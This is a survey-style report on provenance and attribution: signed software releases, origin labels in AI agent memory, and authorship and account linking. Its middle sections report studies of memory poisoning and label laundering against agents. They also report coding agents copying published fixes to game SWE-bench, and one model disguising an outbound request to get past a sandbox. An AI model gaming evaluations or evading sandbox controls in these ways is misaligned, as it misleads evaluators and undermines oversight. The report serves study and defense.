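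GitHub also added a delay to Dependabot, its tool for updating a project's packages. Dependabot now waits three days before proposing an ordinary new version, but still proposes security fixes immediately. The report on TanStack came within half an hour, so a three-day wait would have protected projects that updated only through Dependabot. The delay can work even if nobody installs the malware first, because companies like StepSecurity scan new releases.

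InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that some developers wanted package authors to sign releases with their own keys, as Linux distributions have long done, rather than rely on delays. One reply was that Linux distributions are safer because fewer people can publish updates and updates take time to reach users. On this view, signatures add little, because a compromised build system will sign compromised packages too.

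An author's key could help if it stayed off the build system, but the author would have to check what they were signing. Staged publishing has the same weakness, since its value depends on how carefully the maintainer checks.

### What a missing record means

Most photographs and videos online had no Content Credentials in 2026. Many cameras and apps don't add them, older files never had them, and many websites remove embedded data from uploaded pictures. Software records are also incomplete. According to InfoQ, staged and trusted publishing remain optional, and projects have adopted them unevenly.

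How much a missing record reveals depends on how often honest items have one. Suppose a share h of honest photographs have credentials and no deceptive ones do. A missing record then multiplies the odds that a photograph is deceptive by:

1 / (1 − h)

If 5% of honest photographs have credentials, a photograph's lack of them raises the odds that it is deceptive by a factor of about 1.05, which is almost no evidence. If 95% have them, the factor is 20. But if only one photograph in 1,000 is deceptive, a factor of 20 raises the chance that an unmarked one is deceptive from 0.1% to only about 2%, so a site that blocked all unmarked photographs would mostly block honest ones.

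It is also too generous to assume that no deceptive item has credentials. A deceiver can keep a valid record if it is harmless or reassuring, and remove it if it shows that an image is ten years old or came from an AI image generator. Matching a fingerprint of the image against a database can sometimes recover the removed record, but false matches then become a concern. Kazempourradi and colleagues had this use in mind for their tests.

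A missing record is much better evidence when the verifier has a specific reason to expect one. Some domain owners publish policies in which they ask receivers to reject mail that uses their domain but fails authentication. If a software project has attached attestations to every release for two years, a new release without one is worth checking before anyone installs it.

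## Tracking origins inside AI agents

An AI agent combines material from many places in one task. It might read a web page, a customer's email and a note it saved last month, then write an answer that shows no trace of any of them. A signature on the answer would show which system produced it, as the TanStack attestations showed which system built the packages, but not where the agent's inputs came from or how it arrived at the answer.

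### Labeling inputs by channel

Many agents have a memory, a store of notes from earlier sessions that they search when they get a new question. An origin label records which channel a note came through. In Aegis, an open-source memory system, the user's own messages normally get the label "internal", while text from web pages, tools and other agents gets the label "untrusted". A program that writes to the memory can give its note a less trusted label than it is entitled to, but never a more trusted one.

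The software can assign these labels based on how a note arrived, without checking whether it is true. If a user misremembers the date of a meeting and a web page gives the correct one, the user's date is still labeled internal and the web page's untrusted. The labels help only if false material is more likely to come through some channels than others.

### False memories in Aegis

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured what happens when someone gets false notes into Aegis, the product of Karunanidhi's own company. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions about a long history of chats. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that gave the same wrong answer. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the false notes gave the number as 15.

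These 360 notes made up 1.2% of the memory, and they cut the agent's accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. Aegis screens every note before storing it, but it blocked none of the 360. The screening did better in a separate test, where it caught 83.2% of texts with hidden instructions for the agent and wrongly flagged only 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. The false notes had no such instructions, and a filter could recognize 15 as wrong only if it already had the right number.

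The false notes were newly written, not recycled, but like recycled content they looked like ordinary entries. A genuine but outdated note, from a year when the user did have 15 playlists, would probably pass the same screening and mislead the agent in the same way.

The agent retrieved 15 notes for each question, and 20% of them were false, so it retrieved all three false notes almost every time. A false note ranked first for every question. The false notes had an advantage because they reused the question's wording, and Aegis ranks notes largely by their similarity to the question.

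### The scoring margin

Aegis also takes origin into account when it ranks notes. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score of a note is:

score = similarity weight × similarity + trust weight × trust

Trust is 0 for an untrusted note and 0.7 for an internal one. An untrusted note therefore outranks an internal one if its lead in similarity is larger than:

margin = trust weight × 0.7 / similarity weight

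Aegis shipped with a similarity weight of 0.60 and a trust weight of 0.15, which meant that higher trust could overcome a similarity lead of at most 0.175. The false notes led the genuine evidence by 0.32, so the origin labels made almost no difference. Accuracy was 0.317 with the labels and 0.300 without them, a gap that could easily be chance. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the limit to 0.544.

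The following example uses made-up similarities to show what the change does:

| Note | Label | Similarity | Score, shipped weights | Score, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | untrusted | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| True answer | internal | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| Unrelated chat | internal | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.380 |

The new weights put both the true answer and the unrelated chat above the false answer. If the untrusted note had been a correct answer from a web page, the agent would still have ranked it below the unrelated chat.

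Karunanidhi's results follow this pattern. With the new weights, accuracy on the original poisoned memory rose to 0.475. In a second version of the memory, where 18.7% of the notes were harmless but untrusted, accuracy rose from 0.317 to 0.700. The second result overstates the defense's benefit because none of the harmless untrusted notes contained an answer, so discarding untrusted notes removed distractions as well as falsehoods.

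A third version had no false notes, but the notes with the answers had arrived through an untrusted channel. Accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.042, and the agent never retrieved any of those notes. It usually said that it didn't know instead of giving a wrong answer. In a real memory, the answers rarely all come from untrusted channels. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so an agent with a tenth of its evidence labeled untrusted would lose about a tenth of its answers.

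With the stronger weights, false notes still filled 8.8% of the retrieved places in the original memory. In the other two versions, the same weights excluded every honest untrusted note.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved notes that may be untrusted, instead of lowering the untrusted notes' scores, but hasn't built this. The limit would need to be tight, because every false note in the experiment would have fit into three of the 15 places.

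### How a label gets laundered

Karunanidhi's tests assumed that every label was correct. Laundering undermines that assumption by passing untrusted material through a trusted step so that it appears trusted. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three forms. An agent may summarize a web page and save the summary as its own note. A trusted tool may repeat text that someone untrusted gave it. Several untrusted notes may repeat the same claim and look like independent confirmation.

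Louck treats a defense as a rule, D, that gives each note a level of authority. The levels run from untrusted, through the agent's own notes, to trusted. Authority determines whether a note can lead to a consequential action, such as a payment. The rule is malleable if laundering can raise a note's level without the approval of the user or a trusted source:

D(laundered note) > D(original note)

The theorem has three parts:

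1. A rule is malleable, and therefore unsafe, if it decides from a note's content or from a derivation link inferred from the content.
2. No rule is safe unless the system records each note's origin when it stores the note.
3. A rule that ties authority to the recorded origin is safe, provided that only two independent trusted sources, or the user's fresh approval of the specific action, can override it.

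A good paraphrase of a hostile web page can read exactly like a note the agent wrote for itself. A system that tries to identify the text's origin afterward has only the new wording as evidence.

Under Louck's rule, a source's label passes to anything made from it. A summary of an untrusted page stays untrusted however it is worded, and a tool's output is untrusted if any of its inputs were. Ten untrusted notes that agree carry no more weight than one. Records of what each item was made from can still be useful if the system creates them while the agent works instead of guessing them later. Louck would count such a system as a version of the same method.

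### What the proof assumes

Louck used a computer to check every reachable state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, which came to 3,270 states for the safe rule. A second computer check, combined with an argument by hand, extends the result toward memories of any size.

The third part of the theorem follows almost directly from how Louck set up the model, where an action can happen only if the safety condition is met. Its practical value depends on three assumptions:

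- The labels are right to begin with, which requires every trusted channel to authenticate its sender.
- An attacker can't take over two independent trusted sources or the user's means of approval.
- The system can tell which note supplied the value behind an action, such as the account number in a payment.

The last assumption is hard to meet in practice, because an agent that has read ten notes doesn't record which one it relied on. In one set of experiments, Louck used text matching to identify the note, but acknowledges that an attacker could disguise the value to avoid a match.

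Louck also tested the rules on eight language models. The table gives the share of attempts in which the attacker's action went through:

| What authority depends on | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 68% |
| Content | 0% | 68% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% |
| Recorded origin | 0% | 0% |

Louck wrote the benchmark and the simplified versions of the competing defenses, so the exact gaps deserve some caution. The origin rule also stopped all 1,152 attempts based on four attacks that other researchers had published. But when Louck broke one of the rule's assumptions by giving the attacker control of two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded.

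The origin rule let through every legitimate action that had proper confirmation. The user had to approve any action that relied on an unconfirmed outside source. How often this would happen in ordinary use is unknown.

Louck's guarantee covers an agent's actions but not its answers. An agent that reports 15 playlists instead of 20 hasn't paid anyone or changed a setting, so the rule would let it answer. At most, it could show the user where the number came from.

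### Summaries labeled as the user's words

Laundering by summary can happen unintentionally in widely used software. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex summarize a long conversation when it nears the limit of what the model can read. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in these two programs. In every case, the program inserted the summary as a message from the user.

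This matters because some defenses read the user's latest message to decide what the agent may do. In one test, the user named the account for the rent, and a document the agent read gave a different one. A defense that relied on the summary permitted payment to the document's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59% when another did. The defense never permitted that payment when it relied on the user's own words.

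Fei and colleagues also prove a limit like the one on detectors of recycled comments. If a system sees only text, its acceptance rate for genuine records can exceed its rate for forged ones by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions.

The proposed solution is to authenticate each user message on arrival and pass it unchanged to the defense. The agent can still read the summary. No attack succeeded in 40 test episodes with this change.

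### CaMeL's separation of data from control

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, limits what untrusted material can do instead of ranking or screening it. It separates control, the steps an agent takes, from data, the values it uses in those steps. If a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Ana's email, the email can supply the address but can't add a step such as deleting a file. CaMeL also gives each value permissions that restrict where the agent may send it.

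This protects the plan but doesn't ensure that the values the agent uses are true. Karunanidhi points out that a false memory can mislead the agent without changing any step of the plan. For example, the agent looks up the number of playlists, as the user asked, but reports the wrong number.

In Louck's benchmark, a rule modeled on CaMeL did no better than no defense. But Louck assumed the rule would treat everything in memory as clean, so the result only shows what happens if tracking stops when a value enters memory. Permissions that stayed with a value in storage would avoid this problem. Louck recommends such permissions as the best way to tell which note supplied a value, so the two methods could work together.

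### Coding agents that submit existing fixes

An agent can submit someone else's work as its answer even when its inputs are labeled correctly. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents repair real bugs in open-source projects. The agent gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests grade its change. Every bug already has a published fix, so an agent that can access the fix can copy it.

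In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with 500 tasks reviewed by engineers, discovered that the test environment sometimes contained the fix for a task, because the maintainers had not removed all the later changes from the project's version history. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) confirmed the problem and found that a model in training tended to earn its rewards by looking at those changes. The maintainers have since removed them.

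NIST, the US standards agency, also searched its own logs for such cases. Its *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that OpenAI's o3 solved two of 498 tasks after reading a newer version of the code. Anthropic's Opus 4 looked at some later changes, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on.

Newer models copied much more. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read the logs of 731 runs by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. It usually found the fix on the public web, and less often in the version history, which Jain's copies of the tasks still contained.

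METR, an organization that tests AI models, found the same behavior in other kinds of work. According to NIST, METR reported in 2025 that models had gained access to the reference answers used to check them, among other tricks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an independent attempt to stop one such case by changing the prompt. The agent still copied the reference model, even though the new prompt said that it had to train its own model and couldn't just copy the reference.

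### What a correct answer shows

A copied fix passes the same tests as one the agent worked out, so the tests can't distinguish the two. To see how much copying had raised the scores, Jain removed the version history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Composer 2.5, made by Jain's own company, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Copying also distorted comparisons between models. When the models couldn't access the fixes, Opus's lead over Composer grew from 12 points to 19, while its lead over GPT-5.4 on a related test with several programming languages shrank from 12 points to 7. Subtracting the same amount from every old score therefore wouldn't correct them.

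An agent may copy a fix even when it could solve the task itself. Opus retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points without this help, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the copied tasks on its own. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar share. A leading model had copied the reference fix word for word on 351 tasks, and it still solved 237 of them (68%) with GitHub blocked.

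A correct answer can be evidence that the model has seen the solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned, so an agent could write a good fix and still fail.

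GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task did not mention, and the model recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Jain then found widespread copying from the web on SWE-bench Pro.

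### Work logs as provenance

A work log records an agent's commands and their results, so a reviewer can use it to trace where an answer came from. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of copying, such as downloading a patch file or searching the version history. The log should come from the software that runs the agent, because an agent's own account of its work may leave things out.

In Jain's audit, tests of the output accepted every successful run, while a review of the logs traced 63% of those runs to an existing fix. Jain doesn't report how often the auditor was wrong, but scores dropped without access, which confirms that copying was common.

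Log reviews catch more cheating when the log includes the agent's reasoning. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on logs of agents that had cheated in various ways. At a 5% false positive rate, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of them when the log included the agent's written reasoning and 44% when it had only the commands and results. But a defender can't count on having the reasoning, and an agent may leave out the part that would reveal the cheating.

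In *BenchShield* (2026), a model that read only the agent's log was right 36.4% of the time, worse than guessing, in a test of just 40 logs. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites 96% accuracy for BenchShield's own method, which also uses records from the system that runs and grades the agent. Retrieved fixes are probably easier to catch than many other tricks, because the download appears in the log.

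Kezendirane's experiment shows why an agent's final report is a poor substitute for tracking origins. In three scripted runs, the agent reached a perfect score after doing half of the work correctly. It manipulated the score in two runs and made honest mistakes in the third. The report from the honest run overstated its accuracy, while the report from one of the manipulated runs was literally true.

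Kezendirane then gave AI monitors the full logs of 60 other runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 11 of 14 attempts at manipulation and wrongly flagged 3 of 35 honest failures. When it was also given a list of what each step had changed, it caught 9 and wrongly flagged 1. The same list made a smaller model worse, doubling its false alarms on honest failures from 10 to 20 under one set of instructions. A check with two fixed rules caught all 14 attempts with one false alarm. The rules worked because Kezendirane already knew which tricks to look for, just as an evaluator knows to look for downloads of a published fix.

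NIST found its log reviews more reliable when the reviewing model also had the intended solution. This combines copy detection with provenance. A match with that solution may indicate copying, and the log may show where the agent got the solution.

Evaluators can also prevent agents from looking up existing fixes. Epoch AI, a research organization, blocks network access and deletes the later version history before each run. Dan and colleagues allow the agent to contact only its own language model. With that restriction and repaired tasks, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, although it may have memorized some of the fixes during training.

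### Lookup, memory, accident and concealment

Looking up a fix is often the right thing to do. A programmer who finds that a newer version of a library already contains the repair can apply it, keep the license notice and tell the user where it came from. Jain notes that some tests are meant to measure how well an agent uses such resources. But when a test is meant to measure whether the agent can work out a repair itself, looking one up is a problem because the score no longer measures that ability.

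Memorization is harder to trace, since an agent that recalls a fix from training doesn't run a command to get it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over up to 15 turns to test whether they had memorized SWE-bench Verified's solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix exactly from the task's ID alone. Because GPT-5 was trying to elicit the answers, the test shows that the models could recite some fixes but doesn't establish that they did so when solving the tasks. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), models named the file that needed repair up to 76% of the time from the bug description alone, which also suggests memorization.

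An agent can also come across an answer by accident. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a bug in the program jq. The copy on its machine was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear, and the agent inferred that someone had already fixed it. After this accidental discovery, it deliberately searched for the fix.

A match between two pieces of code is not enough to show concealment. Dan and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini disguised a request for outside software as traffic to its own language model, which was the only address it could reach. The system rejected the request. The disguise is much stronger evidence of an attempt to hide something than a copied fix would be, because an agent copying for an innocent reason has no need for a disguise.

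Many agents don't hide their cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, often presented as ordinary problem-solving. An agent that explains its shortcut may have misunderstood the task, and Kezendirane warns that even labels based on a complete record of actions can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion. When NIST reviews test results, it avoids this question by counting a solution as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the test, whether or not the model understood that purpose.

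## Attribution: holding an author or account responsible

A publisher or school that finds a copied essay usually has to decide whose fault it was, while an evaluator can discount a copied fix without deciding that. The question "who is responsible?" can mean four different things.

Suppose Ana wrote an essay about home networks on her blog. Ben, a freelance writer, copied it and sold it as his own work to a company called Netfix, which posted it from an account named HomeNetworkTips.

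| Question | Answer | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the words? | Ana | An earlier copy, or the writing style |
| Which account sent them? | HomeNetworkTips | The website's logs |
| Which legal person controls the account? | Netfix | Payment or company records |
| Who deserves the blame? | Ben | Ben's messages to Netfix |

A legal person is a human or an organization that can sign contracts and be sued. The credit belongs to Ana, and Netfix may share the blame if it had reason to suspect Ben. If a website bans only HomeNetworkTips, Ben can still sell the essay again to someone else.

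### Recognizing a writer by style

Authorship analysis uses the text to address the first question. In authorship verification, a program counts habits that writers seldom choose deliberately, such as how often they use "although" or where they put commas. It turns the counts for each text into a list of numbers, measures how similar two lists are, and reports the same author if the similarity is above a threshold.

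A word-for-word copy keeps its original author's style, so the program would match the essay to Ana's other writing. Even without a copy of Ana's blog, a mismatch with Ben's other articles could expose him. For example, Ben might normally use "however" once per 1,000 words, or about twice in an essay of 2,000 words, while this one contains it 12 times. A difference that large would hardly ever occur by chance, but an editor who likes the word could have caused it.

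Intrinsic plagiarism detection looks for similar mismatches within a single document, usually by assuming that one person wrote most of the text and searching for passages that don't fit. According to *PlagBench* (2024), this is so difficult that many popular tools compare documents with possible sources instead. *Recursive Style Breach Detection with Multifaceted Ensemble Learning* (2019) describes accuracy at locating style changes as historically low. The best intrinsic detector in PAN's 2011 competition found about a third of the copied text, and only about a third of what it flagged was copied. Intrinsic detection would not help with Ben's essay, which has a consistent style because Ana wrote all of it.

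### Language models that name the author

Some language models can now name a writer from one text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public, so the model must have known the reviewers from their other writing.

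This could help when a copy's source is missing from every archive. Fable named the right account for 31% of new Reddit comments, and for 69% when the account had more than 500 posts in that community over the past year. People whose comments are worth copying probably post often, so they may be easier to recognize.

The method fails for writers the model doesn't know. Desai and colleagues asked Fable to rate its familiarity with each reviewer from 0 to 3. It correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. The method is therefore unlikely to catch a student who submits a friend's unpublished essay.

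Fable's confidence helped predict whether its answers were correct. On the public texts, answers with at least 25% confidence were right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. If that rate held for student essays, a school that checked 10,000 honest ones would still have about 30 confidently attributed to the wrong person.

Altering a copied text makes its author harder to identify. After an AI paraphrased the Reddit comments, the accuracy of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. On a smaller set of private reviews, it fell from about 41% to 15%.

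### Linking accounts to each other

A forum may also want to know whether a new member is a copier it has already banned. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for linking accounts. A language model summarizes each account's posts, a search finds similar summaries, and other models pick the best match and estimate their confidence. When matching LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 accounts on the forum Hacker News, the system found 45.1% of the true matches at a setting where 99% of its answers were correct, compared with 0.1% for an older method.

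The test was probably easier than real use, because the Hacker News users had chosen to link their LinkedIn profiles publicly and the researchers then removed the links. The system also relies mainly on what people say about their work and interests, and less on how they write, so recycled comments could mislead it by describing someone else's life.

The base rate matters here too. Let π be the share of new members who are banned users, T the share of those whom the system links to the right old account, W the share whom it links to the wrong one, and F the share of genuine newcomers whom it links to anyone. The share of its links that are correct is:

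precision = πT / [πT + πW + (1 − π)F]

With made-up rates of 50% for T, 5% for W and 1% for F, 89% of the links are correct if half of the new members are banned users. If one in a hundred is a banned user, 32% are correct, so most of the accusations are false.

A system can stay accurate by making fewer accusations. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system could keep 90% of its answers correct even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, but it would then find only about 9% of the matches.

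A forum that used such a system on everyone would also learn who its honest pseudonymous members are, some of whom may be whistleblowers or people hiding from an abusive partner. In another experiment by Lermen and colleagues, an AI agent searched the web for the person behind a profile for $1 to $4 per profile, so cost no longer protects these members much. It's hard to justify that loss of anonymity to catch a few reposted comments.

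### Imitating another writer

Writing style is weaker evidence of authorship if someone can fake it. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote texts in the style of particular people, and established verification methods still distinguished the imitations from those people's own writing. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) describes whether such impersonation works as contested, and cites another study in which more strategic attacks succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts.

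Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 accounts, giving it only the username and the community. Opus attributed at least one imitation to the target for 45% of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had recognized from real comments. Because the same model wrote and judged the imitations, the figure is little evidence of how other judges would perform. Still, the result suggests that someone could forge a comment and have a model blame a well-known member for it.

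Style can help show whether the person who signed a software change also wrote it, which the signature alone doesn't prove. Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, trained a model on more than 20 years of changes to the Linux kernel. The model compares the code and description of each new change with earlier changes under the same name. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on developers it hadn't seen in training.

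Ravich and Fire also tried the model on two real attacks. In 2021 someone added a backdoor to the programming language PHP under maintainers' names, and the model ranked both forged changes in roughly the most suspicious 1% of the review queue. For 28 forged changes from a 2026 campaign called ForceMemo, a reviewer working down the list would typically have read one innocent change before reaching the forgery. In a simulation with about 60,000 Linux changes, the reviewer would typically have read 50 to 65 innocent ones first. A reviewer could manage that much reading, but accusing someone based on the ranking alone would be reckless.

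The simulation swapped in changes by other developers, who weren't trying to write like the victim. Deliberate imitation is harder to catch. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on C++ programs altered to hide one programmer's style or mimic another's. With a prompt that warned of such tricks, the models reached at most 70% accuracy against one of the attacks, which is poor for a yes-or-no question. Newer models may do better, though *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) found that robustness depends on the features a model relies on as well as its size. One system gave the most weight to comments and preprocessor lines, which an impostor can presumably change without affecting what the program does.

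An impostor could also reuse the victim's own old code. It would have the right style because the victim wrote it.

### Cheap accounts and Sybil attacks

Many sites rely on an account's reputation instead of trying to find out who wrote something. This works only if the reputation reflects the current user's conduct. But an account can earn a good reputation by posting copied comments, as on Slashdot, and anyone who buys or steals an account also gets its reputation.

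If a bad reputation becomes a burden, the owner can abandon the account and open another. Friedman and Resnick analyzed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). When new accounts are free, the threat of losing a reputation deters cheating only if:

value of an established account − value of a new account ≥ gain from cheating

A copier who can make $50 by cheating is deterred only if a new account is worth at least $50 less than an established one. But honest newcomers start with the same disadvantage. In Friedman and Resnick's model, strangers meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have a record, and no other stable arrangement does much better. Letting people change names freely therefore leads to some distrust of newcomers.

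Friedman and Resnick propose a pseudonym that each person can get only once per community, issued so that nobody can tell who holds it. A ban would then last, and members could stay anonymous. But someone still has to check that each person gets only one.

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) why that check is so hard to avoid. He proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one person can always pose as many (a Sybil attack), except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources. For example, a site might make all its accounts solve a puzzle at the same moment, to prove that a different computer is behind each one. An attacker with 100 times the computing power needed for one puzzle can still run 100 accounts.

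Letting members vouch for each other doesn't solve the problem. If a site accepts any account that three members vouch for, an attacker who controls three member accounts can add as many more as they like. Requiring ten would slow the attacker down, but it would also keep out honest people who know only a few members.

### X's payments for copied posts

The social network X pays some users according to how many subscribers see their posts. PetaPixel's *X is Cracking Down on Accounts* (2026) reports that in May X began to identify posts that large accounts had copied from smaller ones and to assign all the views to the original creator. In July X extended this to copied text posts and to copies with added watermarks, intros or other edits. Oostendorp and Sami's rule for Slashdot would only have denied the copier credit, whereas X gives the copier's earnings to the original poster.

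X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in one "cycle", according to Social Media Today, but didn't say how long a cycle is. Bier also said that payouts to accounts that mainly repost other people's work had fallen by about 80% during the year, and that the changes would return more than $1 million to original creators. If that money is for those 1.5 million posts, it comes to about 70 cents per copied post. The figures don't include wrong matches, which matter more under this rule than under most because each one pays somebody else for an honest author's work.

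In September X began moving its creators to its new *Original Content Rewards Program*, which requires a paid subscription, 500 verified followers and 500,000 views by verified users within 90 days. X also checks each creator's identity before paying. These rules make it much harder to run many accounts for profit, since each one needs a real audience. They also shut out honest newcomers, and a small creator whose post goes viral under someone else's name presumably gets nothing unless the creator had already joined the program.

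Since October, X has let users repost a photograph with a link to its creator, and both accounts can earn money from the repost (Hutchinson, 2026, *X lets users share credit on reposted images*). Someone who only wants to share a good picture now has less reason to hide where it came from.

### Vouching for contributors

Open-source projects face the same problem with strangers who submit code. Willison (2026) describes Vouch, a system by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto for dealing with a flood of worthless AI-written contributions. A project keeps a public list of people its maintainers have vouched for, and the software can automatically close pull requests from anyone else. Maintainers can also "denounce" someone to block them.

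In *Vouch*, Hashimoto (writing as mitchellh) argues that contributing used to take enough effort to discourage most unqualified people. AI tools can now produce a plausible change for someone who doesn't understand it, so a plausible submission is now weak evidence of a contributor's ability. By vouching for someone, a maintainer makes one decision about that person instead of starting from nothing with every submission. A newcomer can still open an issue to introduce themselves, and a maintainer can vouch for them in a reply.

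That still favors people confident enough to approach a maintainer, and it depends on the maintainer having time to answer. A project can choose a milder setting that admits everyone it hasn't denounced, but a denounced person can then come back under a new name. A vouch also gives no assurance about any particular change. The trusted maintainer who put a backdoor into xz would easily have gotten one.

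Projects can import each other's lists, so a good contributor doesn't have to start over each time, but mistakes spread too. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by rosslazer, describes a service that collects the lists from across GitHub and gives each person a score, with more weight on vouches from popular projects. The next planned step was to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically. A maintainer who vouched for someone's spelling corrections could then help that person get approved by a security project the maintainer has never heard of.

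A denunciation can spread to other projects in the same way. The list can include a reason, such as "Submitted AI slop", the example in Hashimoto's documentation. If a maintainer misjudges a beginner's honest work, other projects may block the beginner without looking at the work. Vouch lets each project decide whom to denounce and what the consequences are, so there is no common way to appeal. Projects can also blame a whole group, as Linux maintainers did when they banned contributions from the University of Minnesota.

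Hashimoto calls the system experimental. Its documentation doesn't report how many bad contributions it has stopped or how many good contributors it has turned away.

### When the first to post isn't the author

X's rule gives the money to the "original uploader", which is a reasonable guess at the author but can be wrong. If Ana shows Ben a draft and he posts it first, her post will look like the copy. An accurate timestamp would support Ben's claim, and X could then pay him the earnings from her post too.

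Ana might have older drafts or an email in which she sent Ben the text. These would be better evidence than the publication date, but a dated draft shows only that she had the words by then, and Ben could say they wrote it together. A joke or short observation is even harder to attribute, because the first person to post it may have heard it from a friend, or two people may have thought of it separately.

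A person who can read the drafts and question both sides is more likely to identify the real author than software that compares dates. X lets creators appeal if it denies them entry to the program or removes them from it, but its published rules don't describe a way to contest who wrote a particular post.

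## Behavioral context: judging the sender's conduct over time

A defender can learn a lot about an account without finding out who runs it. Suppose HomeNetworkTips posts 40 articles a day, most of them within minutes of a rival site's article on the same subject. The website has good reason to look more closely, even if it never discovers that Netfix controls the account or that Ben wrote the articles.

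Behavioral context shows only that a sender acts like others who caused trouble, whereas identity lets a defender hold the sender responsible and recognize them when they return under a new name. But behavioral context can be useful even when the sender has no name or changes names every day.

### The cost of faking a pattern

Behavioral evidence is worth more when it is expensive to fake. Ramachandran and Feamster, in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, point out that a spammer can change the words of a message for almost nothing, but has much less freedom to change the networks the message comes from. Other signals fall somewhere in between:

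| Signal | A suspicious pattern | What it costs to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Heavy sending when honest people are quiet | Machines that sit idle for part of the day |
| Volume | Dozens of reviews in one day | More accounts, each doing less |
| Repetition | Messages of nearly equal length | Very little, since software can vary them |
| Targets | The same recipients as known spammers | A shorter list, or a separate one for each machine |
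| Network links | Many senders at neighboring addresses | New machines or internet providers |
| Sequence of actions | Joining, posting once and adding a link | Time, and ordinary activity in between |

*Detecting Spammers with SNARE*, by Hao, Syed and colleagues, concedes that a spammer could evade every signal the system uses, but argues that doing so all at once would make a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, less useful. For example, 90% of the clearly legitimate messages in their data traveled about 2,500 miles or less. A spammer could imitate this by having each computer send only to people nearby, but then couldn't aim the whole botnet at one region.

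That argument is weaker for a forum, where an AI agent could cheaply write ordinary comments at plausible hours between the copied ones. A long posting history is harder to produce quickly, although people can buy or steal an account that already has one.

### Catching spammers without reading their mail

Ramachandran and Feamster set up an internet domain with no real users, so all the mail it received was spam. They collected more than 10 million messages between August 2004 and January 2006. Most of the bots (hijacked computers) sent the domain fewer than 100 messages in that time, and about three-quarters were active only once, for less than two minutes. A mail server that relied on its own records would have had almost no history to judge them by.

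One answer is to combine the records of many recipients. Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala, in *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting*, describe a system called SpamTracker that used logs from 115 domains. It worked in three steps:

1. Record which domains each sender wrote to during a six-hour window.
2. Group known spammers that wrote to similar sets of domains.
3. Give each new sender a score based on how closely its targets match one of those groups.

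A previously unseen sender could therefore get a high score if it was working through a familiar list. This was useful because about 10% of the addresses that sent spam on any given day were new to all 115 domains, so no list of known offenders could have included them.

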